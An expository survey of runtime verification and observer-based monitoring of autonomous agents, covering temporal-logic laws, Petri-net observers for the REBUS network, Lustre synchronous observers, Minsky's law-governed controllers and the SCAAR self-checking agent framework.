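# Checking autonomous agents against rules while they run: the observer approach to runtime verification

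## What it means to check an agent's run against a set of laws

Runtime verification checks a computer system against written requirements while the system runs, or from the records of a run. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as checking whether one run of the system satisfies or violates a given requirement. In the observer approach, a separate process, called the observer or monitor, does the checking and takes no part in the system's own decisions. The idea dates from 1979 and at first concerned distributed computer systems, in which many machines exchange messages. Researchers later applied it to software agents, to robots and road vehicles, and most recently to agents driven by language models. The name "runtime verification" came later than the idea. According to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime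 Verification*, the research community that uses the name grew out of a workshop founded in 2001.

An agent is a program or machine that decides for itself what to do and when. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) lists the usual reasons for using one: the place is remote or dangerous, the task is too long or repetitive for people, or it needs faster reactions than people have. Nobody can watch every step in those circumstances, so the monitoring must also be automatic.

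### One law and two runs

Suppose a company uses an agent to clear old customer records out of a database, and a human supervisor approves deletions on a form. The company sets one law: no record may be deleted unless its deletion was approved earlier. A law here is any written rule about what an agent must or must not do. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment, mostly call such a rule a "norm".

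The observer works from events, which are single recorded steps. For example, when the supervisor approves the deletion of record 17, the observer receives the event approve(17). The code that reports events to the observer is called the instrumentation, and the sequence of events so far is called the trace. Bartocci and colleagues count choosing which kinds of event to report as part of writing the requirement, because that choice determines what any law can refer to. For each trace, the observer gives a verdict of violated, satisfied or undecided. The two runs below have four events each, with the verdict on the law after every event.

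| Step | Run A | Verdict | Run B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open(17) | undecided | approve(17) | undecided |
| 2 | approve(17) | undecided | open(23) | undecided |
| 3 | copy(17) | undecided | delete(23) | violated |
| 4 | delete(17) | undecided | approve(23) | violated |

Run A complies with the law, but the observer can confirm this only when the run ends. When the agent opens record 17, the observer can't conclude anything, because no deletion has happened and any deletion may follow. After the approval at step 2, deleting record 17 can no longer break the law. Copying the record to an archive doesn't affect this. When the agent deletes the record at step 4, the observer finds the approval in the trace and reports no violation. The verdict on the law as a whole is still "undecided", because the law covers every record and the agent might next delete record 18 without approval.

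Run B also begins without a violation, with an approval for record 17 and the opening of record 23. Then the agent deletes record 23, for which the trace contains no approval yet. The verdict is "violated", and no later event can change it. The approval at step 4 comes too late because the law requires approval before deletion. An observer that recorded only that some approval had occurred, and not which record it was for, would have passed this run. Leucker and Schallhart make the same point about files, where a requirement to close opened files has to hold for each file separately. Otherwise, a run could satisfy it by closing one file and leaving another open.

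Small as it is, the example raises four questions that recur wherever people have tried this approach.

- What have they written down? The law above lets an approval stand for ever, so if somebody restores record 17 from a backup, the agent may delete it again on the old approval. The company may not have meant that.
- What does the observer see? If an administrator deletes a record from a console that reports no events, the trace stays clean.
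- What can the observer decide? It can reach "violated", as in run B, but never "satisfied" while the run goes on.
- What does anyone do about it? After step 3 of run B record 23 is gone, unless something held the deletion back.

### Why testing and proof beforehand fall short

Engineers ordinarily want to know before deployment whether the agent obeys the law, so they test it by running it on inputs they have chosen and comparing what it does with what they expect. For the records agent, they might prepare fifty databases, some with approvals and some without, and look for deletions that should not have happened. Testing comes very close to runtime verification when the tester supplies only the inputs and attaches an "oracle", a program that judges the outputs. Leucker and Schallhart see two differences in emphasis. Programmers usually write a test oracle directly, whereas a tool generates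 an observer from a high-level statement of the requirement. Runtime verification also seldom involves choosing inputs, so the observer checks whatever run occurs. They suggest that one may think of runtime verification as "testing forever" if the observer stays in the finished product.

Model checking covers far more than testing. It starts from a model, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and a program searches all runs of that model for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, every run of the model meets the requirement, including runs that no tester would have thought of. However, the number of states grows explosively with the size of the system. Runtime verification is easier because it only checks whether one trace is among the permitted ones. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite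 automata, simple machines that read a sequence symbol by symbol. Deciding whether such a machine accepts a given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, which puts it among the problems that computers solve efficiently. Model checking is closer to deciding whether one machine accepts everything that another accepts. That problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. The limitation of runtime verification is that its verdict applies only to the run the observer has followed.

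Testing and model checking are not enough for autonomous agents. Tests sample the situations that the tester foresaw, but an agent that chooses its own actions in a changing environment, which may be shared with other people's agents, keeps meeting situations that nobody foresaw. Model checking faces a more basic obstacle in open systems, which anyone's agent may join. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) point out in *Monitoring norms*, a survey of the field, that nobody may have a specification of the agents in such a system, so there is nothing to check in advance. The agents can then be judged only by their outward behaviour, as it happens or afterwards.

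Having the agent's code is of limited help. Fisher and colleagues, who work on model checking, study agents whose programs state beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, and their tool checks all executions of such a program. Because no model of the real world is exact, they guarantee only that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. For the records agent, the corresponding proof would show that it never deletes a record it believes to be unapproved. If the agent misreads a message and wrongly believes that record 23 is approved, it can delete the record without violating what was proved. An observer that checks the approval form, rather than the agent's beliefs, catches the deletion. Fisher and colleagues' method also requires beliefs that can be inspected, whereas an observer needs only the events. They note that in systems controlled by neural networks, the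 reasons for actions are often quite opaque.

Observers are useful even for programs that have been proved correct, but they don't replace proofs. Leucker writes in *ERCIM News* that a program verified beforehand can still go wrong in operation because of a compiler bug or a mismatch between the expected and actual execution environments. A proof also rests on assumptions about the environment, and perhaps the most natural way to combine the two methods is to have an observer check those assumptions while the system runs.

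### Writing the law down

A law in English is open to interpretation, so the designers of observers usually translate it into a formal language. Formally, a law divides all conceivable runs into good and bad ones. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a ban on drugs, represented mathematically as the set of all infinite runs in which drug-taking occurs at no step.

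The most common formal language for describing such sets is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. Four of them do most of the work:

- *always* A: A holds now and at every later step;
- *eventually* A: A holds now or at some later step;
- A *until* B: B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that;
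- *once* A: A holds now or held at some step in the past.

With these, the company's law takes one line. For every record x:

always ( delete(x) → once approve(x) )

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula requires that, at every step, if the agent deletes x, then an approval of x has already occurred. A forward-looking version is "(not delete(x)) until approve(x)", but "until" requires the approval to happen eventually. A run in which nobody ever approves or deletes record 40 would therefore violate this formula, although it obeys the law. The "weak until" operator drops that requirement, and with it the two versions agree. Alechina and colleagues note that operators about the past add nothing to what LTL can express over infinite runs, but make many laws shorter and easier to read. They also suit an observer, which can evaluate them using only events that have already happened.

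The company's law is a prohibition, with a condition attached. The supervisor's approval acts as a permission, lifting the prohibition for one record, and the agent breaks no law by leaving a permission unused. An obligation demands that something be done. The company might add that the agent must delete every record whose deletion the supervisor has approved:

always ( approve(x) → eventually delete(x) )

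An observer can detect a violation of the first formula but not of this one, even though this one looks like the first reversed. The prohibition is a safety property, a requirement that something never happens. If a run breaks it, it does so at a definite step, such as step 3 of run B, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. The obligation is a liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens. An agent that has left record 17 untouched for a year after the approval may still delete it tomorrow, so no finite trace proves a violation. No finite trace proves compliance either, since a new approval may arrive at any time and go unanswered. The verdict on such a property is always "undecided", and theorists call the property not monitorable.

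An obligation with a deadline is a safety property if the trace records the passing of time. For example, if the agent must delete a record within thirty days and fails to do so, an observer can detect the violation on day 31. The distinction between prohibitions and obligations therefore does not match the one between safety and liveness. Being able to detect such violations is a good reason to include deadlines in laws that an observer will check.

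### Checking during the run or after it

An offline observer reads the log of a finished run. According to Bartocci and colleagues, its advantages are that it does not slow the system down, can read the trace backwards, and generally has the whole run to examine. It could therefore certify run A as compliant, provided the run really ended at step 4. But by the time an overnight audit found the deletion of record 23 in run B, it would be hours too late to stop it.

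An online observer checks events one at a time while the agent runs, because rereading the growing trace at every step would take too long. To check the company's law, it only needs to keep a list of the record numbers approved so far. In synchronous checking, the system halts after each event until the observer has processed it. In asynchronous checking, the observer runs alongside the system, which usually takes less time, but the record may already be gone when the observer reaches its verdict on delete(23). There are also intermediate arrangements. For example, the records agent could run freely while it opens and copies records, and wait only when it asks to delete one. This wait can prevent a forbidden deletion only if the instrumentation reports the request before the database carries it out.

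Leucker and Schallhart warn that in systems where exact timing matters, an observer running on the same machine may change the system's behaviour, so that it satisfies different requirements with the observer than without it. The only simple remedy they see is to run the observer on separate hardware.

### Reporting, punishing and preventing

Runtime verification in the narrow sense ends when the observer detects a violation and reports it. Enforcement means acting on that verdict by blocking, delaying or changing a step, or by imposing a sanction. In a mild example from Leucker and Schallhart, the observer detects that a user has asked a web server for a document without logging in, and additional code displays a login screen. Regimentation goes further and makes the violation impossible, as when the database offers the agent no delete command for a record until an approval is on file.

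Dastani, Grossi and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, show how to both prevent and punish violations in one small program about a railway station. Passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform or board a train. Gates at the entrance would regiment the rule, making it impossible to break, but they would cause queues and restrict passengers' freedom. In the program, one rule declares that being on the platform without a ticket is a violation, and a second imposes a ten-euro fine for it. Being on the train without a ticket carries a special mark, and the language excludes any step that would lead to a state with that mark, so an agent without a ticket cannot board. The system can fine agents only if it can detect who has no ticket. It applies fines automatically, and Dastani and colleagues do not assume that the agents can reason about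 the rules. The fines may therefore not change behaviour, since they can deter only an agent whose program takes fines into account.

Preventing violations is hard to do well. Alechina and colleagues study prevention using a guard, a function that looks at the run so far and returns the next steps the agent may take. A perfect guard blocks every violation, allows all lawful behaviour, and always leaves the system a permitted next step. A guard that refused all deletions would prevent every violation of the company's law but make the agent useless. They show that for an obligation without a deadline, there may be no perfect guard. To ensure that the agent eventually deletes record 17, a guard must force the deletion at some point, which rules out lawful runs in which the agent would have deleted it a little later.

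An observer cannot prevent every action that breaks a law. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. The company's observer may be able to block a delete command from the agent. But if an administrator deletes the record directly and the database reports the event only afterwards, the observer can only record that the law has been broken.

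## The first observers, for distributed systems (1979–1994)

The observer approach comes from LAAS, a laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS in Toulouse. *Observer* (Ayache, Azéma and Diaz, 1979) proposed it for detecting control errors in concurrent systems, in which several processes run in parallel. *Self-Checking software in distributed systems* (Ayache, Courtiat and Diaz, 1982) extended the approach to systems spread over several machines, and *Observer* (Molva, Diaz and Ayache, 1985) presented a checking tool for local area networks. *Observer* (Diaz, Juanole and Courtiat, 1994) gave the general method, with definitions, a procedure for building observers and experience from three networks.

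### Why stopping the network is not enough

Engineers usually tested a distributed system by suspending all or part of its normal operation. Such a test can find a mistake that is always present in the software, but it cannot catch a fault as it occurs during normal operation. For example, a memory cell that gives a wrong reading once a week will probably work correctly during an hour of tests. Diaz and colleagues wanted to catch hardware failures, software bugs and human errors as soon as they had a visible effect.

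Each machine can also check itself while it runs, but it has access only to its own part of the system. Two machines may both act as the sole controller of the network, even though each behaves sensibly when viewed alone. An observer can detect this only by following the messages of both.

### The worker and the observer

Diaz and colleagues divide the system into a worker, the ordinary implementation that does the job, and an observer, a redundant implementation whose outputs can be compared with the worker's. The comparison has three requirements.

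- Redundancy: there must be two distinct copies of the behaviour, so that a fault in one makes it differ from the other. Hardware engineers already duplicated circuits for this reason.
- Reference: the correct behaviour must have a precise definition, which the observer takes from a formal model.
- Visibility: the observer must have access to the worker's significant events.

Designers can make a worker visible to the observer in two ways. The worker can cooperate by reporting its own events, which gives the observer any information it needs but requires changes to the worker's design and software. Ayache, Sbai and colleagues tried this in *Software Redundancy for Error Detection in Distributed Systems* (1982). Alternatively, the observer can spy on the worker, using only information it can read without the worker's help.

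Diaz and colleagues chose spying because it leaves the worker unmodified. Separate teams can then build the worker and the observer by different methods, and one observer can check several implementations of the same worker. Spying also makes detection more reliable, since a fault in a cooperating worker may corrupt its reports along with its behaviour. However, a spying observer has access only to what the worker exposes.

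Spying is easy on a local network where all machines share one cable, called a bus, because every message reaches every machine. The observer connects to the bus like any other machine and receives the traffic. Network software works in layers, and a message from a higher layer may travel as several small packets, so the observer must decode the packets, match them to connections, put them in order and reassemble the original message. Translating raw records into the events that a law mentions is called event mapping. In the Toulouse design, only the decoding depends on the particular protocol, the set of rules by which the machines communicate, so designers can reuse the rest.

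### Why full self-checking proved impractical

The ideal was a system that detects all of its own faults. Diaz and colleagues took their definitions of it from hardware design. Let F be the set of faults the designers consider, and S the set of admissible outputs.

- A system is fault-secure if, for every fault in F and every run, each output is either correct or outside S.
- It is self-testing if, for every fault in F, some behaviour that occurs in normal running makes the fault show as an output outside S.
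- It is self-checking if it is both fault-secure and self-testing.

Parity coding shows why a system needs both properties. Suppose a circuit outputs three bits and adds a fourth so that the number of ones is even. S then contains all four-bit words with an even number of ones. If the correct word is 1010 and one faulty cell turns it into 1000, the number of ones is odd, so a simple check detects the error. The circuit is therefore fault-secure for single-bit faults. But a cell stuck at 0 has no effect while its correct value is 0. If a second cell fails in the meantime, the circuit may output 1100 instead of 1010, which passes the check because it also has an even number of ones. Self-testing guards against this by ensuring that the first fault eventually produces an inadmissible word. Self-testing alone isn't sufficient either, because a fault might produce wrong but admissible words before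 it produces an inadmissible one.

Diaz and colleagues prove that a worker and observer together are self-checking if every fault in F affects only one of them and normal operation exercises all the behaviour that reveals each one's faults. Under these conditions, every fault will show, and when one does, the faulty component will disagree with the working one.

The second condition is impractical because nobody can choose the inputs of a network in service to exercise every part of the program, as a tester can. The code that handles a lost message may run only once a month, and a fault in it goes undetected until then. Each fault must also cause a detectable error before another fault occurs in the other half. Otherwise the two may compensate for each other, so that worker and observer produce the same wrong output and comparing them reveals neither fault. Diaz and colleagues consider a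 design with this guarantee possible but too complex for large systems. It would also restrict observation to workers designed specially for the purpose.

They therefore settle for a weaker notion, the quasi self-checking system, which consists of a worker and a formal observer. The observer's software does not depend on the protocol it checks, so designers can reuse it and take great care to make it reliable. Its data are a formal model of the protocol, which designers verify before use. Such a system does not guarantee that every fault will show, or that somebody will notice a fault in the observer itself. How soon a fault is detected depends on how varied the traffic is.

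### From protocol to observer

The model plays the same role as the written law in the customer records example, but it is stricter. The company's law forbids one kind of deletion and allows everything else, whereas the observer reports any message that the model does not allow at that point. Designers control the strictness by choosing, from experience, which part of the worker's behaviour to model.

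Diaz and colleagues write their models as Petri nets, diagrams for processes that run in parallel. A net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars. Places represent conditions, such as "process 1 is ready to send", and transitions represent events. A token, drawn as a dot inside a place, shows that the condition currently holds. A transition can fire when every place that leads into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition leads to. The distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, gives the state of the whole net. Later researchers also generated Petri nets from the laws of software agents.

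The worked example has three processes that exchange four messages, A, B, F and E. The derivation of its observer takes five steps.

1. The designers model each process as a separate net, with transitions for the messages it sends and receives.
2. They join the nets through a further net that describes the network between the processes. In the example, the network delivers every message and loses none. Sending a message puts a token in a place that means "in transit", and receiving the message removes the token. Without this link, the model of one process could receive A before another had sent it.
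3. They verify the joined net by searching through its markings or by formal proof. For example, they check that tokens cannot pile up without limit and that no transition becomes permanently unable to fire. This is checking in advance, applied to the reference and not to the worker. A mistake in the reference would lead the observer to report correct behaviour as faulty, or to overlook a fault.
4. They hide the events that the observer cannot see. Sending a message puts it on the bus, but receiving it is internal to a machine, so the designers label the receptions "don't care". Hiding is harmless here because the observer is to check only the order of the visible messages. Unseen events became a much harder problem in later work on monitoring norms, where they may matter to whether an agent has broken one.
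5. They reduce the result to a small state machine. A program lists every marking that the net can reach and the events that lead from one to another, treats each hidden event as an empty word, and computes the smallest deterministic machine that allows the same sequences of visible messages.

In a deterministic machine, each message leads from a given state to at most one next state. Hidden events can make it unclear which of several states the worker is in. One state of the deterministic machine represents all of those possibilities, so the observer does not have to choose among them. Diaz and colleagues call two models trace equivalent if they allow the same sequences of events. Stricter forms of equivalence also compare the choices open at each point, but an observer that receives one message after another does not need them.

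For the three processes, the reduced machine is a chain of messages in the order A, B, F, E. Any other order indicates an error.

Tokens in ordinary Petri nets carry no data, which limits the laws an observer can check. A net for the company's law could require an approval before a deletion but could not check whether both concerned record 17. Diaz and colleagues mention a richer type of net that represents data but makes verification harder.

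### Checking the traffic

The observer can run the full net if it is manageable. It starts from the initial marking and fires hidden transitions until a visible message could come next, then waits. If the message that arrives belongs to a transition that can fire, the observer fires it and continues. Any other message means the worker and the model disagree, so the observer saves the necessary information about present and past states and reports an error. The procedure is simpler with the reduced state machine because few or no hidden transitions remain.

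Suppose the messages A, B and E arrive. The observer reports an error at E because the model allows only F after B, but it cannot tell from this error why F is missing. A process may have skipped F, or the real network may have lost it. Diaz and colleagues point out that a lost message shows up when the next one arrives out of turn. The observer itself may also have missed F, in which case the worker has done nothing wrong. Diaz and colleagues left the question of how an observer recovers after losing messages for further work.

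If A and B arrive and then nothing more, the observer reports no error. F may still arrive because it has no deadline, as with the obligation to delete an approved record.

This kind of observer can't prevent errors either. It sends nothing on the network, and by the time it receives a wrong message, the other machines on the bus may have received it too.

### What the observer found on REBUS

REBUS was an experimental local network for controlling industrial processes in real time. It linked programmable regulators and operator displays through interface units on a duplicated bus. *REBUS, A Fault-Tolerant Distributed System for Industrial Real-Time Control* (Ayache, Courtiat and Diaz, 1982) describes the network as part of the research basis for an industrial system called MODUMAT 800.

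Its protocol controls access to the bus. One unit at a time is "primary" and may start an exchange, while the others may only answer it. The units form a ring in a fixed order. When unit 1 has finished, or its time is up, it broadcasts a "primary status" message that hands the role to unit 2. If unit 1 does not do so within a time limit, unit 3 sends unit 2 the message "become primary". Unit 2 then takes over, or ignores the message if it has already received the role from unit 1. This scheme is called token passing, but the token here is the primary role and is unrelated to the tokens in a Petri net.

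The designers had proved that, in the model, only one unit is primary at any time, a lost primary role returns within finite time, and every sound unit gets its turn. Diaz and colleagues then ran an observer on a processor attached to the bus in the same way as the other units. They collected results during debugging and again after the system's release. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the events recorded in the corresponding period.

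| Event | Debugging | After release, until the error | After release, related to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary status" message | 99.6 | 99.9992 | 99.995 |
| "Become primary" message | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Successful recovery | 0.173 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| Unsuccessful recovery | 0.024 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Incorrect recovery | 0.003 | 0 | 0.0028 |
| Two primaries at once | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

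During debugging, users did not notice the faults because the protocol recovered from them and the service stayed correct. The observer showed how often these recoveries occurred. About one recovery in eight failed at first, because the "become primary" message was lost or the unit did not accept it, but a successful recovery always followed. Incorrect recoveries were rarer and more informative. A unit had tried to recover the primary role after failing to detect a normal handover, and the recorded traces pointed to an intermittent malfunction in one interface unit. Diaz and colleagues argue that such hidden faults could have accumulated until they damaged the service.

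After release, the network ran correctly until two units were primary at once. This happened once and made up 0.0001 percent of the recorded events, which implies roughly a million events in that period. The traces led to one unit, which had stopped while it was primary because an incorrect memory read made it execute a "Halt" instruction that was not in its program. The other units correctly established a new primary. A hardware interrupt then restarted the stopped unit, which carried on as primary alongside the new one.

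The proof that there is only one primary did not cover this case, because the model had no unit that stops on a non-existent instruction and later resumes. A test would have found the error only if the memory had failed during the test. The case is therefore good evidence for watching the network while it is in service. The results do not show how many faults the observer missed, because Diaz and colleagues report no trial in which they planted known faults and counted how many the observer detected.

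### Two networks with several layers

The other two applications tested whether the method worked on larger protocols. One was an industrial network, where the observer checked the data link layer and the transport layer above it, but only one at a time because observing both together was difficult to implement. The other was an office Ethernet network with a gateway to the French public data network Transpac, where the observer had models for four layers.

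Such networks have many connections open at once, each with its own state. Diaz and colleagues use the same net for every connection in a layer but run a separate copy for each. The observer creates a copy when it detects a connection request and removes it when it detects a disconnection. Separate copies would also work around the missing data in the customer records example, because a copy for each record would keep the approval of record 17 apart from the deletion of record 23.

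The office network also shows how much a model must allow to avoid false alarms. Normally, one side requests a connection and the other confirms it. But both sides may send a request at nearly the same moment, and priority then determines which side has to confirm. One side may also ask to disconnect before its connection request has been answered. Both cases are correct behaviour, but an observer whose model contained only the normal exchange would report them as errors.

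Diaz and colleagues describe what the observers on these two networks could do, including measuring delays and throughput with the same nets, but they don't report how many errors the observers detected, as they do for REBUS. Both networks also let the observer receive every message. The group did not yet have a solution for networks without broadcast, where several observers would have to cooperate.

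### Observers in the program's own language

A second French group, Halbwachs, Lagnier and Raymond, came to observers through programming language design. Their paper *Synchronous Observers and the Verification of Reactive Systems* (1994, presented in 1993) dealt with programs that react continually to their surroundings, such as controllers. In the language Lustre, such a program runs in cycles, reading its inputs and computing its outputs in each one. A synchronous observer is another piece of Lustre code that runs in step with the program and outputs a single true-or-false value, "ok".

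In *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, Halbwachs and Raymond give the example of a rule that every danger must lead to an alarm before the next deadline. The observer stores one variable, "wait", which records whether an alarm is due. A danger turns "wait" on, an alarm turns it off, and "ok" is false in any cycle where a deadline arrives while "wait" is on. In the run below, the alarm never comes.

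| Cycle | Event | wait | ok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | danger | true | true |
| 2 | none | true | true |
| 3 | none | true | true |
| 4 | deadline | true | false |
| 5 | none | true | true |

A second observer can express an assumption about the program's environment, for example that no deadline falls within the two cycles after a danger. The program then has to obey the law only when this assumption holds.

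Engineers don't need a separate logic to write such laws, and they can run an observer on examples to see whether it expresses what they meant. Rushby (2014), in *The Versatile Synchronous Observer*, adds that engineers easily understand the method because it is like adding a runtime check to a program. However, observers were mainly used before deployment. The model checker Lesar searches the combined states of the program and its observers for one in which the assumption holds and "ok" is false, and testing tools use the observer to check each test run.

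This difference in use explains why "ok" returns to true in the last row of the table, although the program has broken the law. A model checker needs only one cycle in which "ok" is false to find the violation, so the later change back to true does not matter. But someone who checked the flag only occasionally during a real run could miss the violation. Rushby gives a version in which the flag stays false once it has become false.

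## Laws for software agents: checks on messages and checks inside the agent (1991–2006)

The Toulouse observers checked machines that followed one protocol and, on REBUS, shared one bus. Software agents on the internet, by contrast, usually come from different organisations and decide for themselves what to do, and no single cable carries all their messages past one observer. Anyone who wants such agents to obey common laws must therefore decide where to put the observer. Naftaly Minsky of Rutgers University put it between each agent and the network, where it intercepted messages. Caroline Chopinaud and her colleagues at Thales Airborne Systems and the Paris laboratory LIP6 put it inside the agent's program.

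### A controller for every agent

In an early version of his approach, published in 1991, Minsky proposed that one enforced law would define the architecture of an entire distributed system. In *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), Minsky and Ungureanu call this impractical for systems on the internet and report that nobody ever fully implemented it. In their version, a law binds only the members of a group, and agents join voluntarily. The Moses toolkit implements this version.

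Their main example is a database that serves many independent clients. To stop a few clients from overloading it, the owner gives each client a budget of queries. A central coordinator between the clients and the database could enforce these budgets, but it would become a bottleneck, and if it failed, every client would lose access. The coordinator is also unnecessary, because whether a client may send a query depends only on that client's own budget.

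Minsky and Ungureanu give every agent its own controller, a separate process that acts as an observer and enforces the law. A message from agent x to agent y goes first to x's controller, then to y's controller, and finally to y.

- A regulated event is an event to which the law applies. The main kinds are the sending of a message, the arrival of a message, the expiry of a deadline and the failure of an operation.
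- The control state is what the controller remembers about its agent, such as the agent's role or remaining budget. The agent cannot read or change it directly.
- The ruling is the list of operations that the controller must carry out in response to an event. It may change the control state, forward a message to another controller, deliver a message to its own agent, or set or cancel a deadline.

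The law is a function that gives a ruling for every possible event and control state:

ruling = L(event, control state of the agent)

If the ruling is empty, the event has no effect, so a message with an empty ruling goes no further. All controllers in a group hold the same law, but each applies it using only its own agent's control state. To make sure both sides use the same law, the sending controller attaches a hash to the message, which is a short code computed from the text of the law. The receiving controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.

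### The budget law at work

Under the budget law, a client may query the database only while its budget is positive, and each query uses one unit. Every budget starts at zero. A member called the regulator hands out units, and clients may pass them to one another. Suppose the regulator gives client x two units, and x passes one to client y and then tries to send two queries.

| Event at x's controller | Budget before | Ruling | Budget after |
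|---|---|---|---|
| giveBudget(2) arrives from the regulator | 0 | add 2 and deliver the message to x | 2 |
| x sends moveBudget(1) to y | 2 | subtract 1 and forward giveBudget(1) to y | 1 |
| x sends a query | 1 | subtract 1 and forward the query | 0 |
| x sends another query | 0 | empty | 0 |

When x moves a unit to y, x's controller rewrites the message as an instruction for y's controller to add a unit. A dishonest client cannot create units by sending giveBudget, because controllers forward that message only for an agent whose control state marks it as the regulator. x's controller does not forward the last query, so the law prevents the violation instead of reporting it. But x gets no explanation for the missing answer, because no rule requires the controller to send one.

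A controller can also act when no message arrives. In an extended version of the law, a client that sends no query for ten seconds loses its budget. If x receives units at 0 seconds, its controller sets a deadline at 10 seconds. If x sends a query at 6 seconds, the controller replaces that deadline with one at 16 seconds. If x sends no other query by then, the controller reduces the budget to zero and returns the units to the regulator.

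Minsky and Ungureanu contrast this with deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, which can describe what an agent must do but cannot ensure that the agent does it. Their controller can ensure compliance because it stores the budget itself, but it could not force a client to finish a calculation.

### What the controllers cost

Minsky and Ungureanu measure cost by the relative overhead, which is the extra time a message takes divided by the time it would take without controllers. If each controller runs on its agent's own machine, every message needs two evaluations of the law and two short transfers between an agent and its controller. They assume 1 millisecond per evaluation, 0.1 per transfer and 100 for a message between distant networks:

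relative overhead = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1) / 100 ≈ 0.02

A message within a local network takes only about 5 milliseconds, so the relative overhead there is about 0.4. The corresponding figures for a central coordinator are 1 and 1.4. A coordinator that needs 2 milliseconds per message also becomes congested when the whole group sends 500 messages per second, whereas n controllers that share the load evenly can handle 500 × n messages per second.

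These figures were calculated assuming 1 millisecond per evaluation, which was a forecast for a faster version. The prototype needed 3.5 milliseconds. With the prototype's time, the same formula gives an overhead of 0.07 between distant networks and 1.4 within a local one. If a central coordinator still took twice as long as a controller, its overhead on a local network would also rise, to 2.4.

Minsky and Ungureanu report that their experiments generally agreed with the predictions for 3.5 milliseconds, but they give detailed measurements only for the controller. It processed between 290 and 390 events per second on a 296 MHz workstation while serving one to ten clients.

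The owner of an agent could tamper with a controller on the same machine. A trusted organisation can protect the controllers by running them elsewhere on the internet, but a message may then have to make three long journeys instead of one, which raises the relative overhead to about 2. Minsky and Ungureanu mainly address accidental violations, caused by bugs or by ignorance of the law. They also require certified controllers that sign their messages, to guard against deliberate violations.

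### What a controller cannot see

A controller monitors only messages. Minsky and Ungureanu state that their mechanism is not sensitive to an agent's internal behaviour or changes in its internal state. A controller could hold back the records agent's request to a database to delete record 17, but if the agent keeps its own copy of the record, it can delete or alter that copy without sending a message.

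*How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?* (Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues, 2008) describes agents that choose and broadcast television programmes. One law requires every programme to show an age rating, and another requires some broadcasters to subtitle foreign programmes. The agents do their jobs without having to contact one another, so an observer that checks only messages between agents has nothing to check.

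A controller also misses messages that agents exchange outside the group. Agents don't have to use a controller, but a service can require one. If the database accepts only queries sent under the budget law, every client that wants an answer must follow that law. A second database that accepted ordinary queries would undo this protection.

### An observer inside the agent

In *Dynamic Self-control of Autonomous Agents*, presented at a workshop in 2005, Chopinaud, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert put the check inside the agent, where it can reach internal actions. Their framework, SCAAR, takes an agent's program and a set of laws and generates a version of the agent that checks itself. They intended it for critical applications such as embedded and real-time systems. Chopinaud's *Contrôle dynamique d'agents autonomes* (2006) credits the technique to Michel Diaz's work of 1979. As in the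 Toulouse work, a Petri net runs in parallel with the program and shows which events may come next, but each net now represents one law instead of a whole protocol.

The generated agent has two parts. The behaviour part contains the original program and strategies the developer has written for dealing with violations. The control part contains the Petri nets. The agent chooses an action without using the nets, and the control part checks whether that action obeys the laws.

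Chopinaud and colleagues also wanted customers to be able to set laws without knowing how the agents work. The customer writes the laws in English, and an expert translates them into a formal language. Its vocabulary consists of general concepts, such as agent, message, goal, plan and knowledge, and of actions, such as sending a message or creating an agent. Developers can add concepts for their own application. A law has three parts:

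- the concerned agents, to whom the law applies or whom it mentions;
- the deontic assertion, which states what is forbidden or obligatory;
- the application conditions, which state when the assertion holds, using words such as AFTER, BEFORE and IF. A law that always applies needs none.

The language has no separate form for permissions, and in this framework anything that no law forbids is allowed.

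The demonstration system has three kinds of agent. Agent A passes users' problems to agent B, which manages them and hands them to agents of type C to solve. Chopinaud and colleagues give it three laws:

- An A agent must not send messages to a B agent at a rate greater than one per second.
- A B agent must not create a C agent while another C agent is available.
- A C agent must receive three particular messages in order, with no other message in between.

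The third law applies to the receiver, although the sender determines the order of the messages. If B sends them in the wrong order, C's control part can report a violation that C did not cause and may be unable to correct.

### One law from English to Petri net

The limit on A's messages shows how the translation works. The expert first divides the law into its parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
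| Concerned agents | an agent a of type A and an agent b of type B |
| Deontic assertion | FORBIDDEN: a sends a message to b |
| Application conditions | AFTER a sends a message to b, BEFORE 1 second |

The formal law is stricter than the English one. If A sends two messages 0.4 seconds apart and then nothing for a minute, its average rate is far below one per second, but it has broken the formal law. The formal law also does not ensure that B can keep up with its requests, which is the law's purpose. It limits each A agent separately, so five of them could together send B five messages per second without breaking it.

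The generator then translates the law into dynamic deontic logic, which can express that an action is forbidden or obligatory after another action. Leaving out the conditions on the agents' types, the formula is:

[send(a, b, M1)] F(send(a, b, M2)) [time(1)]

The first bracket contains the event that triggers the prohibition, F means "forbidden", and the last bracket gives the time limit. After agent a sends agent b a message M1, it may not send another message M2 within one second.

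The generator builds the Petri net by breaking the formula into elementary expressions, looking up a small net for each and joining these nets. The result has a conditional part, for when the law applies, and a deontic part, for what it forbids or requires. A prohibition uses an inhibitor arc, which prevents a transition from firing while the place at the other end holds a token. If an inhibitor arc starts from several places, it blocks the transition only when all of them hold tokens. The time limit requires a timed Petri net.

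A simplified net for this law needs only one place, which represents "a has sent b a message within the last second". Sending a message puts a token there, and the token disappears after one second. An inhibitor arc connects this place to the transition for sending another message. If another message comes while the token is present, that transition cannot fire, and the control part detects a violation.

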